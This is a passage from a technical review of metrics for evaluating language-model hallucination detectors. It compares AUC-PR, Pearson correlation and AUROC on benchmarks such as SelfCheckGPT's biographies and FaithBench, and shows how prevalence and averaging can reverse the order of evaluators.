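These reversals may have causes other than the difference between AUC-PR and Pearson correlation, which explains the reversal in the eight-sentence example. The table also changes the unit, from single sentences to whole passages, and the label, because a minor inaccuracy counts as a full positive in the non-factual test but as half a major one in the passage test.

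The rank correlations suggest that the gaps between scores are not the main cause. Manakul and colleagues calculated both Spearman's and Pearson's correlations for the passages, and the two were close for most evaluators. For the prompt variant, Spearman's was 78.30 and Pearson's was 78.32. Under Spearman's, BERTScore was still ahead of GPT-3's average token, at 55.90 against 53.93, and LLaMA's least likely token was still negative, at -22.71. If a few extreme scores had caused the reversals, replacing scores with ranks should have changed these results more.

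Averaging over each passage discards the differences between its sentences, which can make the worse evaluator look better. The example below has twelve sentences in three passages.

| Passage | Share hallucinated | Scores of hallucinated sentences | Scores of sound sentences | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | none | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.60 |
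| 3 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.70 |

Within passages 2 and 3, the evaluator ranks every hallucinated sentence above every sound one. If tied sentences are treated as one step, its AP over all twelve sentences is 0.83, compared with 0.66 expected by chance. But the passage with the most hallucination has the lowest mean score, and the correlation between the last column and the share hallucinated is exactly -1.

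Something similar may have happened with LLaMA. A wholly invented biography can consist of stock phrases about a birthplace and a career, without any very unlikely words, while an accurate one may include rare names to which LLaMA assigns a low probability. The paper gives a more general explanation, that models have different writing styles, so LLaMA can assign a low probability to ordinary wording from GPT-3. A difference in style would explain a weak correlation better than a negative one.

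More often, averaging raises correlations because it removes noise. How much it helps depends on whether the evaluator's errors are independent from one sentence to the next. Suppose its score for a sentence is the human grade plus a random error, and the errors have three times the variance of the grades. If the variance of the grades is 1, the correlation across sentences is

r = √(1 / (1 + 3)) = 0.50

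Now average over passages of eight sentences, close to the dataset's mean length of 8.02. If the errors are independent, averaging divides their variance by eight, from 3 to 0.375. The grades lose less variance, because hallucinations cluster in some passages. If half of their variance is between passages and half within them, what remains after averaging is 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 0.5625. The correlation across passages is then

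r = √(0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.375)) = 0.77

The evaluator is no better than before at judging a sentence. If the hallucinations were scattered at random instead of clustered, averaging would shrink both variances equally and r would stay at 0.50. If they were clustered but the evaluator made the same error on every sentence of a passage, perhaps because it had no information about the person, averaging would not reduce the error and r would fall to 0.40. Two evaluators that judge sentences equally well could therefore have passage correlations of 0.77 and 0.40.

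Later tests on the same dataset include a similar pair. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) tested newer language models as replacements for parts of SelfCheckGPT. Mistral 7B, used without further training to judge whether a sample supports or contradicts a sentence, scored 86.13 on the non-factual test and 58.60 on the factual test, slightly above the unigram variant's 85.63 and 58.47. But its passage correlation was only 41.15, against 64.71 for the unigram variant. Errors shared across a passage would produce this result, but an uneven distribution of scores could too. A rank correlation would help distinguish the two explanations.

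Averaging also gives more influence to the 32 passages in which every sentence had a major inaccuracy, which all have a human grade of exactly 1, the maximum. The sentences in the other 206 passages have an average grade of 0.49. Suppose the grades of those passages have the same average and a standard deviation of 0.25. An evaluator that gave a score of 1 to the 32 passages and 0 to all the others would have a correlation of 0.60 with the human grades, slightly higher than BERTScore's 0.58. It would give the other 206 passages the same score, even though some might contain one error and others seven.

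The low scores on the non-factual* test are consistent with this concern, since that test leaves out the 32 passages. They don't prove it, because the test also requires evaluators to separate major inaccuracies from minor ones, which is harder than separating inaccurate sentences from accurate ones. Recalculating the passage correlations without the 32 passages would be a more direct check.

### Changing only the unit or only the measure

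Sawczyn and colleagues used the same measure, AUC-PR, to compare two evaluators on sentences and on single facts. One was their own method, FactSelfCheck, which breaks a passage into facts and checks each one against the samples. The other was SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant, and both ran on Llama 3.1 70B. SelfCheckGPT scored higher on sentences, 93.60 against 92.45, but FactSelfCheck was well ahead on single facts, 93.41 against 86.18.

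Part of that reversal comes from the design of the test. SelfCheckGPT doesn't score facts, so the researchers gave each fact the average score of the sentences that contained it. A true fact and a false one in the same sentence therefore get the same score, unless one of them also appears in another sentence. The sentence test has the opposite bias, because FactSelfCheck has to combine several fact scores into one. Its result depends on the rule for combining them. Taking the highest score gave 92.45, and taking the mean gave 91.01.

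The mathematical part of *SelfCheckAgent* comes closer to changing only the measure. Muhammed and colleagues had GPT-4o solve 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. They gave one label to each whole answer, so there were no sentence labels to average. Of the answers, 823 had major inaccuracies, 38 had minor ones and 137 were accurate.

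| Judge, reasoning step by step | Non-factual | Factual | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.28 | 57.62 | 25.42 |
| GPT-4o | 94.89 | 30.58 | 30.68 |

GPT-3.5 was much better than GPT-4o at ranking accurate answers as the most factual, a task on which a random ranking would score an AUC-PR of 13.7. GPT-4o nevertheless had the higher correlation, and passage averaging can't account for this reversal. AUC-PR for the factual class depends heavily on the few answers a judge rates most reliable, so a handful of confident mistakes can lower it sharply, whereas Pearson correlation depends on all 998 answers, most of which were wrong.

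### Where scores stand now

The table compares the best 2023 result on the biographies with results from 2025. "Step by step" means the researchers asked the judge to reason before answering. Figures in brackets are again lifts.

| Evaluator | Non-factual | Factual | Pearson (passages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT prompt, GPT-3.5 (2023) | 93.42 (0.76) | 67.09 (0.55) | 78.32 |
| SelfCheckGPT prompt, Llama 3.1 70B | 93.60 (0.76) | 74.30 (0.65) | – |
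| FactSelfCheck, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.45 (0.72) | 65.55 (0.53) | – |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 94.00 (0.78) | 74.11 (0.65) | 77.48 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.14 (0.78) | 74.95 (0.66) | 76.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 93.64 (0.76) | 70.26 (0.59) | 78.48 |

Over two years, the best non-factual score in this group rose by 0.72 points and the best factual score by 7.86, while the best passage correlation rose by 0.16. Someone who looked only at the non-factual scores would see almost no progress, even though newer judges are considerably better at identifying factual sentences.

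The ranking also reverses in the last two rows, where GPT-4o beats the much smaller Llama model on both sentence tests but loses to it on passages by 2.15 points. When GPT-4o reasons step by step, its correlation falls while both of its AUC-PR values rise. These differences in correlation are small for 238 passages, so they are weak evidence that Llama is better at comparing passages. They can still change which model a paper marks as best, and the abstract of *SelfCheckAgent* highlights Llama's results on this dataset.

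Comparing these results with chance requires the right class counts. The dataset table in *SelfCheckAgent* swaps the numbers of accurate and slightly inaccurate sentences, although the percentages in its text are correct. The swapped counts would raise the chance baseline for the factual test from 27.0 to 33.1. An untuned RoBERTa model, one of the weaker evaluators, scored 31.20, so it would wrongly appear to perform worse than chance.

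Other recent methods aim to be cheaper to run or easier to interpret, and they score lower. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) generates questions about the names, numbers and other key facts in a sentence, then checks whether a model's answers match the original text. Its AUC-PR for hallucinated sentences was 0.86 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 with Qwen2.5 7B, while SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant reached 0.92 and 0.90 with the same models. With Llama, the two methods differ by 0.06 in AUC-PR but by 0.22 in lift (0.48 versus 0.70).

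*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the facts in a passage with Wikidata, a public database, and explains any conflicts. Its precision-recall area was 0.77, a lift of only 0.15 because 73% of the sentences were hallucinated. Haskins and Adams also report higher recall than the two methods they tested against, but a detector that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall. They suspect that many of the false alarms happen because the system can't find obscure people or details in Wikidata.

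*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) detects hallucinations from a single text, without extra samples. It converts each token into a vector and fits two models of how the vectors change along a text, one from factual examples and one from hallucinated examples. A text counts as hallucinated if the second model predicts it sufficiently better than the first. Of the five ways of producing the vectors, the Llama-3 version scored highest on the non-factual test (85.3) and the factual test (42.4), and the Mistral version scored highest on non-factual* (54.1).

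The 54.1 is slightly above the 53.19 that SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant scored in 2023, but the two figures come from different test sets. Wilson and Akrout fitted their models on 206 passages and tested them on only 32. (These test passages can't be the 32 wholly hallucinated ones, which contain no factual sentences.) They also compared their method only with the BERTScore variant, which scores lowest of the five SelfCheckGPT variants above on both non-factual and factual sentences.

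Using most of the passages for fitting at least keeps the fitting and test data separate. The dataset has no official training portion, and Sawczyn and colleagues warn against tuning a method on the same passages used to evaluate it. They therefore declined to compare their results with an earlier method that had six settings tuned on the full dataset. When the best scores differ by less than a point, even a little of this tuning could change which method ranks first.

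The judges in the table also date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't show how well the strongest current models would do. Those models have little room to improve on the non-factual test, where the best lift is already 0.78. They have much more room on the non-factual* test, but the 2025 results in the table don't include it.

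## Can scores be compared across datasets, languages and units of text?

Scores from different datasets usually can't be compared directly, because both AUC-PR and r depend on prevalence as well as on the evaluator. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes a classifier that separates the classes equally well in two settings, with an AUROC of 0.934 in both. Its average precision (AP) is 0.918 where half the cases are positive but 0.463 where 5% are.

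Two rates describe an evaluator at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound texts that it flags. Each rate involves only one class, so adding more sound texts of the same kind changes neither. Precision combines the classes and therefore depends on the prevalence, π:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

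Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, checked this formula on simulated data. He applied it to a classifier's results on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives to predict the precision-recall curve for a test set with one positive for every ten negatives. The prediction closely matched the curve from an actual test set with that ratio.

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019) uses the same idea to calculate AUC-PR at one reference prevalence for every dataset. In the ten-sentence ranking with hallucinated sentences at ranks 1, 3 and 6, TPR at rank 3 is 2/3 and FPR is 1/7, so precision there is 0.82 at 50% prevalence, 0.67 at the actual 30% and 0.34 at 10%. Averaging the precisions at ranks 1, 3 and 6 gives the same ranking an AP of 0.84 at 50%, 0.72 at 30% and 0.52 at 10%.

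This correction requires the evaluator's scores, or at least both rates at every threshold. A published AUC-PR is not enough, because curves with different shapes can have the same area. Readers who have only the area and its baseline can calculate normalised lift, but this removes only part of the effect of prevalence. In the example from Baygin and colleagues, lift is 0.84 at 50% prevalence and 0.43 at 5%. Lift rises with prevalence for any evaluator that does better than chance at every threshold.

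For r, a published value and its prevalence are enough for an approximate correction. Instead of converting r to d and back with McGrath and Meyer's formula, Babchishin and Helmus adjust it in one step:

adjusted r = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

Here k is the label's standard deviation at the new prevalence divided by its standard deviation in the data. For yes-or-no labels, both methods give the same result. The adjusted r is the same at 10% prevalence as at 90%, but AUC-PR for hallucinated texts keeps rising as hallucinations become more common. Moving from a dataset with 50% prevalence to one with 90% lowers r and raises AUC-PR, even if the evaluator is equally good on both.

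### Prevalence can change which evaluator is best

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that a change in prevalence can also reverse the order of two classifiers. Suppose evaluator X ranks half of the hallucinated texts above every sound one and scatters the other half at random among the sound texts. Evaluator Y mixes all the hallucinated texts evenly with the top-scoring tenth of the sound texts.

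| Prevalence | AUC-PR of X | AUC-PR of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Y is better when the classes are equal in size, because the top tenth of the sound texts is then small compared with the hallucinated class. At 5% prevalence, that tenth contains almost twice as many texts as the hallucinated class, so Y's precision is only 0.34 at every level of recall. X still finds half of the hallucinations without a false alarm.

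Such reversals can't happen if one evaluator has the higher TPR at every FPR. If neither does, a researcher could choose a test set whose prevalence favours a particular evaluator. Brabec and colleagues therefore recommend reporting prevalence with every AUC-PR and, where possible, plotting AUC-PR over a range of prevalences.

The same problem affects the choice of a reference prevalence. Siblini and colleagues compared model rankings on four datasets in which less than 1% of cases were positive. When they recalculated AUC-PR at a reference prevalence of 50%, the rankings agreed more with AUROC than with the original AUC-PR. They recommend a reference prevalence close to that of the actual task.

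### Sentences and atomic facts in a multilingual study

*Comparing Hallucination Detection Metrics for Multilingual Generation* (Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2024) reports r and AUC-PR side by side, with a random baseline. The study used BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual language model, to generate short biographies in 19 languages. Native speakers checked some of the English and Chinese texts against Wikipedia. The paper's summary of the annotations lists 111 sentences, averaging 4.76 facts each, and 102 atomic facts that the annotators had rewritten as separate sentences.

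The best evaluator used an NLI model to estimate whether any sentence in the Wikipedia article entailed the generated text. Another version compared the text with other biographies that BLOOMZ-mt had written about the same person. The researchers also tested measures of word overlap, including ROUGE-2 precision, the share of the text's two-word sequences that appear in the article.

The table shows AUC-PR on a scale of 100, with normalised lift in brackets.

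| Evaluator | Unit | r | Factual | Non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sentence | – | 10.84 | 82.86 |
| Random | Atomic fact | – | 52.11 | 43.56 |
| Entailment by Wikipedia | Sentence | 0.49 | 65.32 (0.61) | 94.96 (0.71) |
| Entailment by Wikipedia | Atomic fact | 0.35 | 68.00 (0.33) | 63.69 (0.36) |
| Entailment by other samples | Sentence | 0.31 | 40.32 (0.33) | 90.86 (0.47) |
| Entailment by other samples | Atomic fact | 0.23 | 60.71 (0.18) | 57.48 (0.25) |
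| ROUGE-2 precision, Wikipedia | Sentence | 0.21 | 30.05 (0.22) | 89.08 (0.36) |
| ROUGE-2 precision, Wikipedia | Atomic fact | 0.19 | 53.28 (0.02) | 46.25 (0.05) |

Raw factual scores are higher on atomic facts than on sentences, slightly for entailment by Wikipedia and much more for ROUGE-2, while non-factual scores are lower for both. All 12 evaluators in the study follow this pattern because factual items are much more common among the atomic facts.

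Lift falls in both columns, from 0.61 to 0.33 for factual items and from 0.71 to 0.36 for non-factual items. The drop for factual items is the stronger evidence that entailment works less well on atomic facts, because their prevalence rose, which should have raised lift. The prevalence of non-factual items fell, which could explain part of their drop.

A raw score of 94.96 also looks more impressive than it is because low scores are impossible at such a high prevalence. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that no ranking can reach certain combinations of precision and recall, and that the size of this region depends only on prevalence. The worst possible ranking puts every negative text above every positive one. In a large sample, its AUC-PR is

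minimum AUC-PR = 1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) / π

When 82.86% of sentences are non-factual, the lowest possible precision-recall AUC for detecting them is about 0.64. An evaluator would score about 64 in the non-factual column even if it ranked every factual sentence as more suspicious than every non-factual one.

### What the correlation and accuracy columns compare

For sentences, Kang and colleagues correlated the scores with a graded label, the share of a sentence's facts that Wikipedia supports. An atomic fact is either supported or not, so its label is 0 or 1. The drop in r from 0.49 for sentences to 0.35 for atomic facts therefore combines a change of unit with a change from graded to binary labels.

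The sentence labels also differ between r and AUC-PR. A sentence with three supported facts out of four is labelled 0.75 for the correlation but counts as non-factual for AUC-PR, which requires every fact to be supported. Giving this sentence a fairly high score would help an evaluator's r but hurt its AUC-PR.

Kang and colleagues say they calculated AUC-PR from continuous scores and used hard labels only for accuracy. At a threshold of 0.5, entailment by Wikipedia was 78.97% accurate on sentences and 64.18% accurate on atomic facts, against a random baseline of 50%. But if either of the random AUC-PR values for sentences is close to the true prevalence, labelling every sentence non-factual would be right 83% to 89% of the time. That would be more accurate than entailment by Wikipedia, even though AUC-PR shows that the underlying scores are informative.

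### Checking the random baseline

The random values in the table are hard to reconcile with each other. Every sentence is either factual or non-factual, so the two prevalences must add up to 100%. The exact expected AP of a random ranking is slightly higher than prevalence, and for N units the values for the two classes add up to

1 + (H_N − 1) / (N − 1)

where H_N is again 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. This sum doesn't depend on prevalence. On the paper's scale of 100, it is 103.9 for 111 sentences and 104.2 for 102 atomic facts. The published values add up to only 93.7 for sentences and 95.7 for atomic facts. A different number of units wouldn't resolve the mismatch, because the expected sum is above 100 for any dataset with both classes. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the random values.

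The comparison between units doesn't depend on which of the two values is right. Subtracting each value from 100 gives an alternative baseline for the other class.

| Entailment by Wikipedia | Lift with published baseline | Lift with alternative baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Factual sentences | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Non-factual sentences | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Factual atomic facts | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Non-factual atomic facts | 0.36 | 0.30 |

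Every lift for sentences is still higher than every lift for atomic facts.

A second mismatch is more serious. The annotation summary gives a support rate of 0.29 for atomic facts, but the random AUC-PR for factual ones is 52.11. With a prevalence of 29%, the lift would be 0.55 for factual items and -0.25 for non-factual ones. Entailment would then rank non-factual items worse than chance, which is hard to reconcile with an r of 0.35. Excluding the 47% of facts that annotators could not verify would raise the supported share to 0.55, but the paper doesn't mention excluding them. The class counts for this test would show which baseline is correct.

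### English, Chinese and the other languages

Kang and colleagues also give separate results for English, where the difference between sentences and atomic facts is much smaller.

| Entailment by Wikipedia, English only | r | Factual | Non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.31 | 45.43 (0.33) | 90.27 (0.44) |
| Atomic facts | 0.33 | 66.67 (0.27) | 63.69 (0.30) |

Lift for factual items fell by 0.28 from sentences to atomic facts in the combined data, but by only 0.06 in English, where r rose slightly. The English results therefore give much less support to the paper's conclusion that NLI-based evaluators fail on simple facts. With so few units, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

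Adding Chinese sentences to the English ones raises r from 0.31 to 0.49. Entailment may work better on Chinese sentences than on English ones, but merging datasets can also raise r by itself, for example if sentences in one language have both higher entailment scores and more supported facts. The paper doesn't report the corresponding Chinese results separately, so both explanations remain possible.

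For the other 17 languages, Kang and colleagues had no human labels and compared the evaluators with each other. The correlation between entailment by Wikipedia and entailment by other samples was 0.55 in English and 0.05 in Korean. But BLOOMZ-mt's biographies averaged 78.3 tokens in English and 2.0 in Korean, so the Korean evaluators often had almost no text to score.

Prevalence can vary between languages too. For *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi generated biographies in 19 languages with models from three families. Hallucination rates differed between languages, especially between those with many digital resources and those with few. Raw AUC-PR would therefore differ between languages even if an evaluator separated hallucinated from sound texts equally well in all of them.

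### How the choice of texts changes the results

Researchers often decide the prevalence of a test set themselves. In medical studies, for example, it may depend simply on how many healthy controls they included, as *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* points out.

Using equal numbers of hallucinated and sound texts is easy to correct for if the texts in each class are a random sample. TPR and FPR are then the same on average as in the full dataset, so the precision formula can give precision at the original prevalence. But discarding texts makes both rates less certain. Brabec and colleagues tested an image classifier on a dataset in which 0.1% of the pictures showed one kind of lizard. They removed other pictures at random until the share was 1%, and repeated this 30 times. The precision-recall curves varied considerably, although each used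 about 5,000 images. Keeping all the images and adjusting precision with the formula avoids this noise.

Selecting difficult texts changes TPR and FPR as well as prevalence, so correcting for prevalence cannot recover the results on the full dataset. Suppose two yes-or-no evaluators each label 90% of texts correctly in a dataset with equal classes, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 18% of the texts, and exactly one of them is right each time. If a benchmark includes only those texts, each evaluator's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, its r from 0.80 to 0 and its AP from 0.86 to 0.50.

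Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench* as a benchmark of difficult summaries, which they identified by disagreement among five detectors, including a GPT-4o judge. Each source passage had ten summaries by different language models, and the researchers kept passages with at least seven difficult summaries. After they removed unsuitable passages, 750 summaries remained.

The highest balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* was 62.31%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the percentage of each class that a detector labels correctly, averaged across the classes. Four of the five detectors used to choose the summaries were also tested, and they scored between 51% and 56%. Their scores are low partly because of this selection, as in the example with two evaluators. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because several detectors that weren't used to choose the summaries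 also scored close to 50%. Those detectors may share weaknesses with the ones that were used.

Bao and colleagues warn that their hallucination rates and detector rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries. *FaithBench* is useful for finding cases that current detectors handle badly, but a score of 62% there doesn't contradict a much higher score on a random sample.

*FaithBench*'s labels also allow several definitions of hallucination. Annotators distinguished unwanted hallucinations from questionable ones, which people might reasonably dispute, and benign ones, which the passage doesn't support but a reader would accept. The average prevalence across the ten language models is 57% if only unwanted hallucinations count, 67% if questionable ones are included and 77% if benign ones are too. A random evaluator's AUC-PR would therefore rise from 0.57 to 0.77 on the same texts.

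### Recomputing precision for real use

A user who knows roughly how common hallucinations will be can recompute precision before deploying an evaluator. GPT-5-mini's verdicts on the 300 Llama answers from Valjakka and colleagues provide an example. The judge's TPR was 0.843 and its FPR was 0.090. If 5% of answers are hallucinated in real use,

precision = 0.05 × 0.843 / (0.05 × 0.843 + 0.95 × 0.090) = 0.33

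In 1,000 answers, the judge would flag about 42 of the 50 hallucinated ones and about 86 sound ones. Two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms, compared with 12% in the original test.

| Prevalence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (original test) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| 2% | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Even a nearly faultless evaluator has low precision when hallucinations are rare enough. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that finds every positive case and wrongly flags only 1% of negatives. If there are a hundred negatives for every positive, half of its flags are false alarms.

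Small errors in FPR affect precision much more at low prevalence. If GPT-5-mini had flagged 10 of the 166 sound answers instead of 15, its precision in the original test would have been 0.92. If it had flagged 20, its precision would have been 0.85. At a prevalence of 5%, these precisions would be 0.42 and 0.27. A test set for this calculation therefore needs many sound texts, even though they are not the class of interest.

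For evaluators with continuous scores, researchers can make the same adjustment at every threshold. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends drawing the curve for the prevalence expected in the target population, and possibly for several others. A user can then choose a threshold with acceptable precision at the expected prevalence instead of the one that worked best in a balanced test.

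The formula holds only if TPR and FPR are the same in real use as in the test, which may not be true. In medicine, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity (TPR) and a lower FPR where the disease is rarer. Something similar could happen with hallucinations if a more accurate language model made fewer obvious mistakes. If GPT-5-mini's TPR fell to 0.70 and its FPR to 0.05, precision at 5% prevalence would rise from 0.33 to 0.42, but the judge would miss 30% of hallucinations instead of 16%.

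*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows in simulations that when the reference labels contain errors, even measured recall changes with prevalence. Rates measured against imperfect human labels can therefore give the wrong precision for a new setting, even if the evaluator behaves the same way there.

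## When is the ROC area or a fixed-threshold measure a better choice?

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. Unlike precision, these two rates don't depend on prevalence, so AUROC doesn't either. It equals the share of pairs of one hallucinated and one sound text in which the hallucinated text scores higher, counting ties as half. In the ten-sentence ranking with hallucinated sentences at ranks 1, 3 and 6, that share is 17/21, or 0.81, whichever class is positive.

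### The case for AUC-PR when positives are rare

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that a classifier can have a good ROC curve and still produce many false alarms. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false alarms divided by the number of negatives, so when negatives are plentiful, even a low FPR means many false alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the threshold where one classifier found half the positives, its FPR was 0.16. That is 160 false alarms in the smaller dataset and 1,600 in the larger one, so precision falls from 0.76 to 0.24 while the ROC curve stays the same.

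The simulation also included two classifiers with the same AUROC but different strengths. One ranks many positives at the top, with few negatives among them, but scatters the other positives widely. The other mixes negatives with positives even at the top of the ranking but leaves few positives near the bottom. The areas below follow from the simulation's score distributions.

| | Strong at the top | Weak at the top |
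|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUC-PR with 1,000 negatives | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| AUC-PR with 10,000 negatives | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Partial AUROC (FPR up to 0.1) | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar conflict in real data when they tested tools that search for microRNA genes, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUC-PR of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUC-PR, 0.106. Both beat the chance AUC-PR of 0.008, but someone who saw only RNAmicro's AUROC would probably expect far fewer false alarms than the tool produces.

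In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply that imbalance doesn't inflate AUROC. When they simulated the same classifiers with positives making up 1%, 10% and 50% of the data, AUROC stayed constant while AUC-PR changed drastically. They argue that the ROC curve doesn't conceal poor precision, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from TPR and FPR.

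For users who care mainly about the top of the list, Richardson and colleagues recommend partial AUROC, the area up to a chosen FPR, rescaled so that random ranking still scores 0.5. This measure separates the two simulated classifiers (last row of the table). But the user has to choose the FPR limit, and a sensible limit depends on prevalence. If 50 of 1,000 texts are hallucinated, a limit of 0.1 allows up to 95 false alarms, almost two for every hallucination in the data.

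### Which errors each measure rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUC-PR is the better measure for unbalanced labels. They found the claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it. Their first theorem writes the two areas in matching form:

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

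Both means are over the positive texts, using each one's score as the threshold t. F(t) is the share of all texts that the evaluator flags at that threshold. In the ten-sentence example, FPR at the three hallucinated sentences is 0, 1/7 and 3/7. The mean is 0.19, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. F(t) at the same sentences is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Dividing each FPR by F(t) gives 0, 0.48 and 0.71, with a mean of 0.40. The share of sound sentences is 0.7, so the AP is 1 − 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.72.

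The factor (1 − π) is the same for every evaluator on a dataset, so it can't change their order, but dividing by F(t) can. F(t) is small when the threshold is strict, so false alarms near the top of the list carry more weight in AUC-PR than in AUROC. Prevalence still has an indirect effect, because F(t) counts flagged positives as well as flagged negatives, so a change in prevalence can reverse the order of two evaluators by AUC-PR.

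The second theorem concerns mistakes, which McDermott and colleagues define as pairs of neighbouring texts in the wrong order. The ten-sentence ranking has two mistakes, at ranks 2 and 3 and at ranks 5 and 6. Swapping either pair raises AUROC by 1/21, from 0.81 to 0.86. Swapping the higher pair raises AP from 0.72 to 0.83, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.76.

McDermott and colleagues state that correcting a higher mistake always raises AUC-PR more. This is usually true of AP, but it can fail when positives are sparse at the top of the ranking and dense further down. For example, if the four hallucinated texts are ranked 5, 6, 7 and 9, moving the last one up a place adds 0.014 to AP, while moving the first one up a place adds 0.0125.

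The third theorem compares two groups that differ in how common positives are. Suppose the scores are calibrated in the group where positives are rarer, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of being positive. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the correction that raises AUC-PR most will almost certainly be in the other group. McDermott and colleagues simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made the change that most improved either AUROC or AUC-PR. Improving AUROC helped both groups about equally, but improving AUC-PR favoured the 5% group and, in one version of the simulation, lowered the AUROC of the 1% group.

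The evidence from real data is weaker. Across four datasets, divided by sex and by race, results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias grew with the difference in prevalence. The theorem also assumes perfect calibration, which McDermott and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

The groups in a hallucination study could be topics, such as the commonsense and scientific questions in *HalluScan*, with prevalences of 2.5% and 93%. Choosing a detector by AUC-PR on the combined answers could favour one that ranks scientific answers well and commonsense answers badly. AUROC on the combined answers can be high for a program that only distinguishes the topics. With equal numbers of each kind, a program that scored every scientific answer 1 and every commonsense answer 0 would have an AUROC of 0.95. Calculating either measure separately for each topic avoids both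 problems.

### Matching the measure to the use

Saito and Rehmsmeier show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful precision, and McDermott and colleagues show that imbalance alone doesn't determine which evaluator is better. The order of evaluators X and Y by AUC-PR reversed between 50% and 5% prevalence, and the 5% case alone illustrates both points. X ranks half of the hallucinated texts first and scatters the rest, while Y mixes all the hallucinated texts with the top-scoring tenth of the sound texts. The table covers 1,000 texts, 50 of them hallucinated.

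| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| AUC-PR | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Hallucinations among the 25 highest scores | 25 | 9 |
| Texts flagged to catch 45 hallucinations | 805 | 131 |

A reviewer with time for 25 texts should choose X, which has the higher AUC-PR. But a hospital that needs to catch nearly every hallucination would have to review four-fifths of all texts if it used X, so it should choose Y, which has the higher AUROC. The labels are equally unbalanced in both cases.

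McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC-PR when false alarms do serious harm and fairness between groups is not a concern, and AUROC when misses do serious harm. But when a user has a specific requirement, a more direct measure is better than either. For the hospital, that could be FPR at a recall of 0.90, which is 0.80 for X and 0.09 for Y. If false alarms must stay below a fixed share of flags, it could be the highest recall within that limit. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) takes this second approach. It rejects AUROC for the usual reason, and AUC-PR because it doesn't keep the share of false alarms under a limit.

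McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing evaluators without a particular use in mind, because it gives equal weight to correcting any misranked pair. This is a reasonable default, and AUROC's fixed chance level makes results easier to compare across datasets. AUROC was also the measure least affected by prevalence in Babchishin and Helmus's data. But equal weighting is still a choice, and it matches the priorities of few real users.

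When one class is rare, random predictions can score far from AUROC's fixed chance level of 0.5. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) scored random predictions 100 times at each class ratio from 99:1 to 1:99. AUROC averaged 0.5 at every ratio, but at the most extreme ratios, the runs that beat chance were above it by about 0.25 on average. With a single hallucinated text in the test set, a random evaluator is about equally likely to get any AUROC from 0 to 1.

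### Measures at one threshold

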